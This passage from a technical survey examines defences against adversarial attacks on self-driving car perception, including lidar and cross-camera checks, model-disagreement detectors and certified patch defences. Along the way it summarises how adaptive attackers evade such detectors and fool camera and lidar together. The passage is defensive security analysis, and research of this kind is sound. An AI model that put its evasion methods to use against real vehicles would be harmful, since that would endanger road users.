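| Sensors under the attacker's control | Objects misclassified | Misclassified objects detected |
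|---|---|---|
| Camera | 89% | 99% |
| Camera and lidar | 90% | 98% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 90% | 85% |
| Camera, speed sensor and lidar | 91% | 73% |

This tests the premise directly, and detection does fall as the attacker controls more of the observations. Of the two extra sensors, the car's speed sensor is more useful than the lidar because it provides information that the boxes lack. The attacker's control of the lidar made little difference, because the network can estimate relative velocity from how quickly a box grows.

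The paper compares the 99% in the first row with the simpler version's 86% and attributes the improvement to the extra inputs. However, the simpler version was tested on real driving videos and the version with extra inputs in a simulator, so the change of data may account for some of the difference. The false-positive rate was about 8% in the simulator and 5% on real videos.

Man and colleagues also drove behind a truck with a 40-inch screen on its back, and in other trials projected images onto the vehicle ahead. PercepGuard, now with speed as an input, detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the screen showed people while both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a normal walking speed. It caught every adaptive attack, but these used the smallest patch size, which had rarely evaded detection in simulation.

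### Solid objects, paint and shadows

PercepGuard used lidar only for velocity. A more direct check would compare the detected objects with the distances that the lidar measures. Suppose an edited image contains a car 1.8 m wide and 15 m ahead. A lidar that sends a pulse every 0.2 degrees would aim about 34 pulses at it in each horizontal sweep. If there is no real car, the pulses continue to whatever lies beyond. The table shows what the distances would reveal in several attacks, based on how lidar works and not on an experiment.

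| False part of the scene | Lidar distances | Use to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Car added to the image file | No surface where the car should be | Refutes the car |
| Pedestrian missing from the camera model's output | A solid shape on the crossing | Reveals the omission |
| Picture of a person on a truck's screen | A flat surface the size of a truck | Casts doubt on the label |
| Chalk or paint on the road | Flat road | Little or none |
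| Shadow on the road | Flat road | Little or none |

Paint is a few millimetres thick at most, usually too thin for a car's lidar to measure. Lidar distances may still help if the camera model classifies a painted line as a kerb, because a kerb has a measurable height. But they can't expose a false boundary if the real one would also be flat, such as the edge of the asphalt. Lidar also records how strongly each pulse returns, and road paint often reflects more than asphalt. This difference might distinguish a painted line from a shadow, but not a legitimate line from one that an attacker painted.

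Wang and colleagues recommend cross-checks with lidar or radar, arguing that visual changes do not affect these sensors. Their argument is good in the case of shadows, since lidar provides its own light, but weaker for wet roads, where water can deflect the lidar pulses and reduce the signal that returns.

Comparing sensors can also cause false alarms. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 2 m in 0.1 s, so poorly synchronised sensors can give conflicting readings without any attack. A lidar on the roof can also detect objects that are hidden from a camera behind the windscreen.

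### One object against both sensors

Most automated cars in production combine several sensors, a design known as multi-sensor fusion. Its security depends on the assumption that an attacker can't mislead all of them at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) challenged this assumption with a single solid object. The object's shape determines both how it looks to a camera and where it reflects laser pulses, so an attacker who designs the shape influences both readings without hacking either sensor.

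Cao and colleagues searched for shapes that made the combined system fail, 3D-printed the result and recorded it with real cameras and lidar. They report that the attack worked from different positions and carried over to other fusion methods. A check that compares the two sensors' detections would raise no alarm if both sensors missed the object, because their outputs would agree.

The pulses still return from the object, though, even if the network that processes them fails to recognise it, so a simpler rule might help, such as stopping for anything in the lane above a certain height, whatever its class. The rule would need to ignore harmless things like plastic bags and spray, and the attacker could make the object low enough to fall below the threshold. Researchers are still studying these joint attacks, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on the perception of automated vehicles, describes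 multi-sensor fusion as an emerging threat.

### Comparing two camera views

Two cameras with overlapping views provide another check, even on paint and shadows. If the road is flat and the defender knows where each camera is mounted, they can map every road pixel in one image to a point on the ground, and that point to its position in the other image. A shadow that crosses the overlap in one view should continue in the other.

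MIRAGE gives each of its six camera images a separate latent code. The generator receives the same road layout for all six, but nothing forces the edits to agree, so a shadow in the front view may not continue in the front-left view. Wang and colleagues say the edits are coherent in practice because the search uses the errors in one shared map to adjust every view. This may be enough to keep the main features consistent, but the map contains only dividers, boundaries and crossings, so shadows and wet patches don't have to line up.

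A cross-view check is therefore a plausible but untested defence against MIRAGE. It would cover only the strips where two views overlap, so an attacker could keep the changes near the centre of the front view. Slopes and differences in exposure would also cause some disagreement between clean images. An adaptive attacker could penalise mismatched edits during the search, or design one pattern on an overhead plan of the road and render it in every view. A pattern chalked on a real road would pass the check because both cameras would record the same chalk.

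## Disagreement between models

Two perception models may interpret the same chalk pattern differently, even though two cameras would both record it. A disagreement check runs several models on one input and flags the input if their outputs differ by more than a threshold. It needs no second sensor or earlier frame, and in principle it covers paint, shadows and wet asphalt as well as edited files. It assumes that an attacker can't make all the models err in ways that keep their outputs within the threshold of each other. For example, the check raises an alarm if one model misses a road boundary that another detects, but not if both miss it.

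### What three models add

Suppose three models each miss a certain road boundary in 58% of attacked scenes. How much comparing their outputs helps depends on whether they fail in the same scenes.

| Models that miss the boundary | Independent errors | Coinciding errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 42% |
| One or two (the check raises an alarm) | 73% | 0% |
| All three (the attack passes) | 20% | 58% |

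If each of the three models fails in 58% of the scenes and their errors are independent, all three fail together in 0.58³ of the scenes, or about 20%. If their errors coincide, all three fail together in 58%, so the second and third models add nothing.

Real models probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Suppose 40% of the attacked scenes defeat every model and errors in the rest are independent. A model that fails in 58% of attacked scenes overall then fails in 30% of the remaining ones, so all three models fail together in 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30³, or 42%. Adding models barely lowers this rate, which can't fall below 40%. If all errors were independent, ten models would fail together in 0.4% of attacked scenes.

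An alarm does not show which model is right. A majority vote would do worse than a single model in this example, because at least two of three independent models would miss the boundary in 62% of scenes. Voting improves on a single model only if each model is right more often than wrong.

There are two reasons to expect semantic attacks to cause errors in several models at once. First, many driving models are trained on the same few public collections of street scenes. If those contain few kerbs under hard shadows, none of the models has had much chance to learn what such a kerb looks like. Second, the shadow removes contrast from the image itself, so it affects every model that processes the image, whereas pixel noise exploits the weights of a particular network. Wang and colleagues describe the diffusion model in MIRAGE as only a search tool. In their view, the real threat is that natural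 combinations of shadow and road texture reliably degrade map construction. If they are right, a second map model trained on the same recordings may well have the same weaknesses.

A defender can try to train the models to differ. Halmosi and Jelasity describe a segmentation ensemble by Bär and colleagues in which one network, the dynamic student, learns to differ from another member. This makes the members' errors less likely to coincide by chance, but it does not stop an attacker who targets all the members at once.

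### Transfer between segmentation models

An attacker who doesn't know the second model has to rely on transfer, where an attack prepared on the first model also misleads the second. Xiao and colleagues, whose spatial check compares labels from overlapping patches, also tested transfer in 2018. They trained three segmentation networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, and computed noise that made one of them output a Hello Kitty cartoon. That network gave at least 96% of the pixels the intended label, but the noise rarely worked on the other two. Noise did transfer between classifiers built on the same architectures, as it usually does. Xiao and colleagues suggest that segmentation networks differ in how they use the context around a pixel, but they did not test this explanation.

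Three years later, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*. Their attack randomly rescales the image and its label map at every step of the search so that the noise works on objects of many sizes. It could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness steps. The table gives the mIoU of four models on PASCAL VOC photographs when the attacker prepared the noise on another model, a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image).

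| Second model | Backbone | Clean images | Ordinary attack | Attack with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | ResNet-50 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| PSPNet | ResNet-101 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| DeepLabV3 | ResNet-101 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| FCN8s | VGG-16 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The backbone mattered far more than the rest of the design. DeepLabV3 with the same backbone failed almost completely even under the ordinary attack, while a second PSPNet with a deeper backbone kept nearly half its score. Adding a second segmentation model with the same backbone therefore gives a defender very little extra protection against noise, even if the rest of its design differs.

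These scores are only indirect evidence for a disagreement check, because they compare each model's output with the correct labels and not with the other model's output. Gu and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, so two models could both score close to zero and still produce quite different label maps, which would raise an alarm. The 2018 attack had to produce the same false map on every model, which is closer to what an attacker needs to pass the check. Their later result refutes the idea that noise rarely transfers between segmentation models, but it doesn't show that the models would make the same errors.

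*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) still describes existing attacks as transferring poorly between segmentation models, and reports that its method raises the success rate by 8.55% on average across four models and three backbones.

There is less evidence on generative attacks, and it is mixed. The AdvSPADE scenes by Shen and colleagues harmed other segmentation models far less than their target, so a second model would have disagreed strongly with the first. But the MIRAGE images shifted the planned path of a driving model whose weights the attacker had never used. The check depends on how often two models make the same mistake on a generated scene, and neither result measures this. Both attackers also prepared their images on a single model, while an attacker who expects a second model would prepare them on more than one.

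### Combined defences against an attacker who knows them all

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They gave the attacker full knowledge of every component and tested three combinations, each on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, or both. The attacks succeeded on every image tested.

The first combination, feature squeezing, runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the class probabilities differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy on digits against attacks that did not account for the defence. He et al. searched for images that misled the classifier on both the original and the smoothed copy, and kept those that also passed with fewer colours. On CIFAR-10, the average change to the image, measured as L2 distance,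 rose from 0.21 without a defence to 0.60 with feature squeezing, which was still hard to see. The attacked images also produced less disagreement than clean ones, with an average score of 0.168 against 0.225. Lowering the threshold would therefore have flagged clean images before most attacks.

The second combination used separate networks. One generalist chooses among all ten digits, and up to twenty specialists choose among subsets, such as the digits that attacks most often confuse with a 3. The defence treats an image as suspicious if the networks are not jointly confident. The attacker looks for an image x′ that minimises

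‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ J(F_j(x′), y*)

where x is the original image, F_j is the j-th network, and the penalty J falls as that network gets closer to the false label y*. The sum covers the generalist and every specialist that can output y*. He and colleagues found images on which all of these networks agreed on the false label with more confidence than they usually have in clean digits. Compared with fooling a single network equally confidently, the change to the image had to be only 6% larger.

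That 6% is the best available measure of how little independence such an ensemble may have. The networks had different tasks but had learned from the same digits, and a change in one direction affected nearly all of the networks.

For the third combination, He and colleagues used three detectors that other teams had designed separately, and raised an alarm if any one of them did. The average change needed to evade detection on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18 but remained invisible, partly because attacks transferred between detectors. Attacks prepared against either of the two stronger detectors evaded the weakest one more than 90% of the time and the other stronger one about half the time. Attacks prepared against the weakest detector evaded the other two only 18% and 21% of the time, so an attacker does best to prepare against the strongest detector available.

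These results are for pixel noise on small images, and segmentation models may be harder to fool at the same time than digit classifiers. But the sum in the formula works for any set of models whose gradients the attacker can compute, and a semantic attacker could use it to search over shadows and textures. Against that attacker, the joint failure rate is the share of scenes for which the search can find a change that defeats all three models, not the 20% or 42% from the example above.

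### Two tasks in one network

Running several full networks is expensive, so some defenders compare several outputs of one network instead. Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, used a network that labels every pixel and also estimates its distance from the camera. The two tasks share an encoder, which extracts the features, and each has its own decoder. Where a car ends and the road behind it begins, there should be an edge in the photograph, a jump in distance and a change of label. The check works as follows:

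1. Extract the edges from the photograph, the distance map and the label map.
2. Compare each of the three pairs with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical pictures.
3. Raise an alarm if at least two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds, which the defender chooses on clean images.

Klingner and colleagues also trained the network to make its edges line up better. They then attacked both tasks at once with white-box access. The adaptive attacker added a term rewarding consistent edges to the search. The table shows the share of attacked images the check caught on two street-scene datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, with thresholds that flagged 5% of clean images.

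| Typical change per pixel value (of 255) | KITTI, not adapted | KITTI, adapted | Cityscapes, not adapted | Cityscapes, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 39% | 38% |
| 4 | 26% | 28% | 84% | 83% |
| 8 | 74% | 77% | 100% | 99% |
| 16 | 98% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

At an attack strength of 1, the check does barely better than flagging images at random. On KITTI, attacks of strength 4 or less could already mislead the network to a large degree, so an attacker there only needs to keep the noise weak and doesn't have to adapt to the check.

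Klingner and colleagues conclude from the matching columns that even full knowledge does not help the attacker, but Tramèr and colleagues call such a match a warning sign. The attack tried to damage both outputs as much as possible while keeping their edges consistent, and Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that these aims conflict. An attacker who wants to remove one pedestrian does not need to damage the rest of the label map. The search also used an approximation of the check, because the edges of the final label map provide no gradient. Carlini and Wagner had to correct their search before they defeated the dropout detector, and nobody appears to have made a comparable effort in these experiments.

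Much of the detection comes from comparing the photograph with a single task's output, rather than from disagreement between tasks. On Cityscapes, against a simple one-step attack of strength 4, the full check caught 100% of images, while comparing the photograph with the distance map alone caught 97%, and with the label map alone 98%. The check also flagged 99% of Cityscapes images with random noise of strength 4, although random noise usually harms the outputs less than an attack does. Grainy images from a camera at night could therefore trigger the check.

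Klingner and colleagues tested no semantic attacks. Their check compares edges in the photograph, the distance map and the label map, so it could miss a generated car that the network accepts as a car, since all three should then show the same outline. It could also wrongly flag a real shadow, which puts an edge in the photograph but should leave none in the two maps. Even on clean KITTI images, the average similarity between the edges of the photograph and those of the label map was only 0.21. Klingner and colleagues also warn that the check may miss local changes because it computes its scores over the whole image, and they suggest applying it to separate patches.

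### One network's own uncertainty

An approach that needs even less computation looks for unusual uncertainty in a single output. For each pixel, a segmentation network computes a probability for every class, and the entropy of those probabilities is high when the prediction is uncertain. In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) average the entropy, two similar measures and the probability of each class over the image, which gives 22 numbers per image on Cityscapes, with its 19 classes. In their best version, they train a simple classifier to tell clean images from those altered by one kind of attack, then test it on other kinds.

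The classifier's accuracy reached 100% for some attacks and was above 80% for every attack that aimed at a particular false label. It also classified 96.9% of images correctly when the attack removed all pedestrians from the output of one Cityscapes model, although that attack left most of the label map intact. These figures somewhat overstate the classifier's accuracy, because each was measured at the best of 40 thresholds. The pedestrian attack could also change pixel values by up to 25 steps out of 255, so the classifier may have reacted to the effect of strong noise rather than to the missing people.

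The method did worst on a strong iterative attack in which any wrong label counted as success. Under that attack, the network assigned large areas to a few wrong classes with high confidence, so the average uncertainty fell below its usual level. Uncertainty can therefore rise or fall under attack, and an attacker can presumably steer it to the value of an ordinary image. Maag and Fischer assume that the attacker may know everything about the segmentation network but that the detector stays secret, or at least that nobody attacks it, so all their results are for attackers who don't try to evade it. A semantic attack may evade the detector without being designed to, since a network can be as confident when it mistakes a wet patch for a kerb as when it recognises a real one.

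Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, look for uncertainty in a batch of images. Their method, from June 2026, compares a window of recent images with a stock of clean ones, using the features of the classifier under attack. One of its two statistics measures how spread out the features are:

V = average of k(x, x) − average of k(x, x′)

Here k measures the similarity between the features of two images, and x and x′ are independent draws from the same set. With Zhou and colleagues' kernel, an image has a similarity of 1 with itself. If clean images have an average similarity of 0.8 and attacked ones 0.6, V doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The other statistic measures how the features respond to random noise added to each image, since attacked images often lie close to the border between two classes. A permutation test sets the threshold.

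Earlier tests of this kind used the maximum mean discrepancy and needed many images. In one comparison, such a test caught 91% of attacked batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. *USAD* reports detecting practically every attack that changed pixels by up to 4/255, using batches of 10. The experiments used classifiers of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs and included batches in which a fifth of the images were attacked. Zhou and colleagues state that the method withstands an adaptive attack designed for it.

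The guarantee on false alarms would not hold in a car, because it assumes that clean windows come from the same distribution as the reference stock. Zhou and colleagues note that harmless shifts can also trigger the test. Ten successive frames are far more alike than ten drawn from a varied stock, so V would be unusually low on almost every clean drive. A defender could compare a window with earlier windows from the same drive, but then any sudden change of scene would look like an attack.

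### Honest disagreement

Models also disagree without an attack. Maag and Fischer report that, on clean Cityscapes images, their DeepLabv3+ mislabels 6.8% of pixels and their HRNet 5.5%. The two networks would disagree on 1.4% of pixels if DeepLabv3+ made all of HRNet's errors with the same wrong labels, and on 12.3% if their errors never overlapped. A pedestrian of 4,000 pixels covers 0.2% of a Cityscapes frame, so a threshold on overall disagreement would have to detect a change several times smaller than the networks' disagreement on clean images.

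Comparing the outputs object by object avoids this dilution but gives more chances for a false alarm. Suppose each model misses some real boundary in 5% of clean frames. If the errors are independent, two models disagree about the boundary in 9.5% of frames, or 57 times a minute at ten frames a second, and three models disagree in 14%. If the errors always coincide, the models never disagree. A defender needs independent errors to catch attacks, but they also produce false alarms, so the only way to have both few missed attacks and few false alarms is to use models that rarely err on clean scenes. The errors will also cluster in difficult conditions such as low sun, when the car most needs a reliable warning.

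Disagreement can also come from an unreliable second model. The two vision-language models that judged the MIRAGE images rarely agreed on which ones looked wrong, and together they were not a good detector.

A foundation model might still provide a more independent check than another network trained on street scenes, because its training data are much broader. The vision-language models that MohajerAnsari and colleagues adapted to driving were more robust to unseen attacks than conventional networks. To evaluate such a pair as a detector, a tester would have to count the attacked scenes in which both models make the same error and the clean scenes in which they differ. Each model's average loss gives neither number. The test would also need an attacker who uses both models when searching for attacks.

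Such a model's speed limits how many scenes it can check. A defender might save computation by running it only when two smaller models disagree, but it would then skip every scene in which the smaller models make the same mistake.

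## Certificates against any change to a limited region

A disagreement check fails if the attacker finds an image on which all the models make the same mistake. Testing cannot prove that no such image exists, but a certificate can, for a stated set of changes. For patch attacks, the set usually includes every change confined to one rectangle, which may lie anywhere in the image but may not exceed a size the defender chooses in advance.

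The proof holds for any content the attacker puts in the rectangle, whether noise, a printed sheet or a flawless generated car, so a better generator does not weaken the guarantee. Knowing the defence doesn't help the attacker either, because the proof also covers images designed to evade it. The proof assumes only that the rectangle is small enough and that every pixel outside it is unchanged.

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) presented Demasked Smoothing in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. To their knowledge, it was the first certificate of this type for segmentation. It works with an existing segmentation model without retraining.

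### Hiding each part of the image in turn

Demasked Smoothing has two modes. Certified detection raises an alarm where an attack may have changed a label, and works as follows:

1. Cover a vertical strip of the image with a mask. Make further versions with the strip moved sideways, until any patch of the permitted width disappears completely behind at least one mask.
2. Fill each masked strip by inpainting, using only the visible pixels.
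3. Run the segmentation model on each filled version and on the original image.
4. Compare the labels pixel by pixel, and raise an alarm at every pixel where they are not all the same.

If the patch is w pixels wide and the mask m pixels, the mask can move m − w + 1 pixels at a time and still fully cover every possible patch position at least once. For an image 10 pixels wide, a patch 2 pixels wide and a mask 4 pixels wide, the mask moves 3 pixels at a time, so three masked versions of the image are enough, with masks over columns 1–4, 4–7 and 7–10. The first mask covers only part of a patch in columns 4 and 5, but the second covers all of it. Each of the other eight patch positions is also fully covered by at least one mask.

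Suppose the model labels a pixel in column 9 "road" in the clean image and in all three versions. The attacker changes columns 5 and 6 to turn that label into "wall".

| Masked columns | Label in the clean image | Label in the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| None | road | wall |
| 1–4 | road | wall |
| 4–7 | road | road |
| 7–10 | road | wall |

The attacker may control three of these labels, because the patch is visible in three of the images and can mislead both the inpainting and the segmentation. But with columns 4–7 masked, the visible pixels are the same as in the clean image, so the inpainting and segmentation again give "road". The attacker can avoid an alarm only by making the other labels "road" too, which leaves the label unchanged.

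The proof requires that all the versions agree on the pixel in the clean image and that the inpainting model always returns the same output for the same input. A diffusion model that starts from random noise would break the second requirement unless the defender fixed the noise. The proof holds even if the inpainting is poor, but poor inpainting leaves fewer pixels on which the versions agree. When Yatsura and colleagues left the strips black instead of inpainting them, the share of pixels with a certificate and the right label fell from 63% to 21% on 200 images.

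### Restoring the label by majority vote

Certified recovery aims to return the right label despite the attack, and it hides far more of the image. The defender divides the image into columns as wide as the largest permitted patch and makes five versions. The first shows only columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second shows only columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, so each column is visible in exactly one version. Inpainting reconstructs the missing four fifths of each version, and each pixel gets the label that most versions give it.

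A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two versions. If all five versions labelled a pixel "road" in the clean image, at least three still do after the patch is added, and "road" wins the vote. With four versions, the vote could end in a tie. If a patch can affect T versions, the defender needs at least 2T + 1 versions. Yatsura and colleagues also tried layouts of smaller blocks with seven or nine versions, but columns gave the best results.

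Detection needs only one version of the input that the patch cannot affect, while recovery needs most versions to be unaffected. Similarly, an error-correcting code can detect more flipped bits than it can correct.

### Results on ADE20K

The table gives results for BEiT-B, a segmentation model that was close to the best at the time, on the 2,000 validation images of ADE20K. Recall is the share of a class's pixels that have both the right label and a certificate, averaged over classes. Large classes, such as buildings and sky, fill more than 20% of the images in which they appear.

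| Measure | Detection, 1% patch | Recovery, 0.5% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with a certificate and the right label | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| Certified recall, large classes | 57% | 41% |
| Certified recall, all classes | 33% | 13% |
| mIoU on clean images | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Pixels with the right label but a false alarm | 20.0% | not applicable |
| Time for 2,000 images on five processors | 2 hours | 1.2 hours |

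Detection does not change the model's output, so 0.53 is also the score without a defence. Recovery lowers that score by more than half, even without an attack. The certified shares were lower, at 47% and 30%, for an older model on a second dataset, COCO-Stuff-10K.

The share of certified pixels can overstate how good a defence is. For comparison, Yatsura and colleagues tested a simpler recovery method that blacked out most of the image and skipped the inpainting. The model labelled nearly everything "wall" and had an mIoU of 0.004, yet 28% of the pixels were certified and correctly labelled, because ADE20K contains many walls.

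The false alarms are more serious for a car. The paper describes the 20% as a share of the correctly labelled pixels, but its figures are consistent only if it is a share of all pixels. About 24% of the correctly labelled pixels raised a false alarm. Almost every clean frame would therefore contain false alarms, and on a Cityscapes frame they would cover about 420,000 pixels. The defender could ignore alarms that cover only a small area, but would then also miss attacks that change only a small area.

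Detection took 3.6 seconds per image on five graphics processors of a type introduced in 2017. Processing ten frames a second would require about 180 of these processors, and Cityscapes frames are larger than most ADE20K images. Newer processors are much faster, and the defender can process all the versions at the same time, so the delay depends on the hardware.

### Real pedestrians raise the alarm too

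The masks hide real objects as well as attacks. If the defender used 20 masks on a Cityscapes frame, as in the ADE20K tests, each would have to hide a strip 240 pixels wide to cover every patch up to 145 pixels wide. At least one of them would completely hide a pedestrian 40 pixels wide. The inpainting model fills the strip using only the surroundings, so it will probably put road or wall there. The versions then disagree, and the check raises an alarm at the pedestrian whether or not there is an attack.

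A generated pedestrian of the same size would raise the same alarm, because the check ignores realism. It therefore detects flawless fakes but cannot distinguish them from real objects. The gap in certified recall between large classes and all classes fits this explanation.

An attack on a pedestrian is also not guaranteed to raise an alarm. Suppose the attacker places a patch on the road directly below the pedestrian. The masks run the full height of the image, so a mask that hides the patch can also hide the pedestrian, and the model then labels the inpainted area "road". If the patch makes the model output "road" there in the whole image and in the remaining versions, all the labels agree, so the pedestrian is missed and no alarm is raised. Yatsura and colleagues did not test such an attack, but their theorem does not exclude it, because the versions did not agree on the pedestrian even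 in the clean image. Square masks would hide less of the scene, but with the same width and spacing the defender would need about 200 of them instead of 20.

The detection theorem thus depends on the clean image, which a car under attack does not have, so the absence of an alarm at a pixel does not prove that the pixel's label is right. The 63.6% is an estimate, based on clean test images, of the share of a scene that an attacker cannot change without raising an alarm.

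Recovery does allow a proof for the frame the car has received. If an attacker has altered one patch of the clean image, restoring that patch is also a one-patch change to the frame. When all five versions of the frame agree on a pixel's label, no one-patch change can alter that label, so the clean image must get the same one. An attacker can still prevent certification by making two versions disagree. To estimate how many pixels would remain certified under attack, Yatsura and colleagues certified clean images against two patches at once, which requires at least nine versions. With each patch covering 0.1% of the image, 42% of ADE20K pixels qualified.

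### What fits into 145 pixels

A square covering 1% of a Cityscapes frame is about 145 pixels wide, and one covering 0.5% is about 102 pixels wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, as in the earlier example of the three posts, a car 1.8 m wide spans 145 pixels at a distance of about 12 m. Any closer car is too wide for the 1% square. A shadow across a 7 m wide road, 15 m ahead, would span about 470 pixels.

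The vertical masks provide some extra protection because they hide the full height of the image. The same proof therefore covers any change, however tall, inside a strip 145 pixels wide. A lamp post or several patches one above the other would fit.

The defender can choose a larger limit. On 200 images, certified detection still performed well with a patch covering 5% of the image, which would be 324 pixels square on Cityscapes. Recovery got steadily worse as the limit rose to 2%. Recovery can also cover several patches, but each additional patch requires more versions, and each version then shows less of the scene.

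Some small edits are not covered by the guarantee because they also change pixels outside the certified rectangle. The certificate covers an inpainted car only if the attacker splices it into the untouched photograph, not if the generator re-renders the whole frame. A physical object can also void the guarantee if its shadow extends beyond the rectangle. A wet road or a change in the light affects most of the frame, so no small mask can cover it.

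### Later certificates

Demasked Smoothing still seems to be the only region certificate for segmentation, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists no other in its review of related work. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer segmentation certificate, based on networks whose output can change only by a limited amount when the input changes a little. It reports real-time speed on Cityscapes, about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an image. The guarantee limits the size of the change but not its area, so it does not cover a generated car.

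*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies which classes are present in scenes with several objects. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies PatchCleanser, a certificate for classifiers, to each.

| Dataset | Average precision, undefended | Defended, clean images | Certified against one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

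The output indicates that an image contains a pedestrian but not where, so a planner would need another model to locate the person. For object detectors that also draw boxes, *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision* (2025) reports that a model called Ad_YOLO+ has better provable robustness and clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) notes that certified defences have to fix the size and number of patches in advance. It also reports that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences, although some defences resist them better than others.

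Most of the recent work concerns classifiers. PatchCleanser runs the classifier on an image under every pair of masks and certifies the image if the label is right every time. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that on ImageNet it achieved 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different set of masks and reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher.

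The share of images that get a certificate depends heavily on their subject, as traffic signs show. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to images of German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, equivalent to a sticker about 9 cm wide on a 60 cm sign that fills the image. With a normally trained classifier, only 4.8% of the images got a certificate. A mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from a limit of 80. With one of the two networks tested, none of the 651 speed-limit images got a certificate.

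Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on masked signs, which raised certified accuracy to 60.0% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 96.1% to 93.7%. Accuracy was 85.7% under an actual patch attack that was not adapted to the defence, but 60.0% is the figure to use for adaptive attackers because it is a lower limit for any patch. They trained each network only once and tested 2,000 images, all with digital patches. Training on masked images cannot help pedestrian segmentation in the same way, because a completely hidden pedestrian leaves nothing to learn from, whereas a partly masked sign may still show a useful edge or colour.

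Zhou and colleagues consider the case where a deployed system receives an image that already contains a patch. Earlier masking methods certify a classifier's label only if the whole image and all its masked versions get the same label. In a successfully attacked image the labels differ, because the version that hides the patch gets the right label and the whole image gets a wrong one. PatchCURE, the earlier method they tested, therefore certified none of the successfully attacked images. Their method, MRCert, uses up to four masks at once, so that one can hide the existing patch while the others account for a possible second patch. It certified the right label for 35.1% of successfully attacked ImageNet photographs when the patch covered 0.5% of the image, and for 24.8% when it covered 2%.

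### Training against generated patches

*SegGuard* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2024) defends segmentation models against patches without proving robustness. A generator learns to produce patches that make the model fail, and the model trains on scenes containing them. The two train in turn, so the generator always attacks the latest version of the model. The defender discards the generator after training, so the segmentation model runs as fast as before, at about 8.5 milliseconds per image for the network DDRNet.

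The patches in the main tests measured up to about 300 by 600 pixels on Cityscapes, or 8.6% of the frame, compared with 1% in the main tests of Demasked Smoothing. The attacker had white-box access to the defended model. The table shows DDRNet's results against patches that the attacker optimised pixel by pixel, a method not used in training. All scores exclude the area under the patch. The last column gives results for patches designed to spread one class over the scene, measured as the IoU of that class and averaged over 19 target classes.

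| Training | mIoU, no patch | mIoU, general attack | IoU of the targeted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| With a small generator | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| With a large generator | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With the large generator, the model lost almost nothing under attack. With the small one, it did nearly as well against the generator's own patches, with a targeted-class score of 0.76, but scored only 0.27 against the unfamiliar patches. Testing only with the small generator would have made the model look safe.

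The strong result may have similar limits. Gittings and colleagues optimised each patch to work on many scenes, and a patch designed for a single frame would be a harder test. The patches were also bright and abstract, because the search did not reward realism. A model that has learned to ignore such patterns may still accept a generated car, and it should not learn to ignore everything that looks like a car.

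## Certificates against semantic changes

Mask-based certificates cannot cover a wet road or a change in the light. Another kind of certificate limits how the scene changes rather than where. The defender describes the change with one or more numbers, called parameters, such as the density of fog or the angle of a car, and proves that the model's output stays the same over a range of their values. If the proof covers fog densities from 0 to 0.5, no density in that range can change the output. Each pixel may still change by a large amount, because the range limits only the fog density.

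A certificate guarantees only that the output stays constant across a given range of semantic changes. If the model mislabels a sign in clear air, a certificate may prove that it also mislabels the sign in fog. Papers on classifiers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which the certificate covers the whole range.

### Smoothing over a parameter

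A range of fog densities produces infinitely many possible images, so the defender cannot test them all. In randomised smoothing, the defender instead draws many random fog densities, applies each one to the image, runs the model on every version and averages the class probabilities. The smoothed model's label is the class with the highest average.

Suppose the random values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Suppose also that two changes in a row amount to one change of their combined size, as when someone shifts an image by 3 pixels and then by 2. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, show that no change smaller than R can then alter the smoothed label, where

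R = (s/2)(F(pA) − F(pB))

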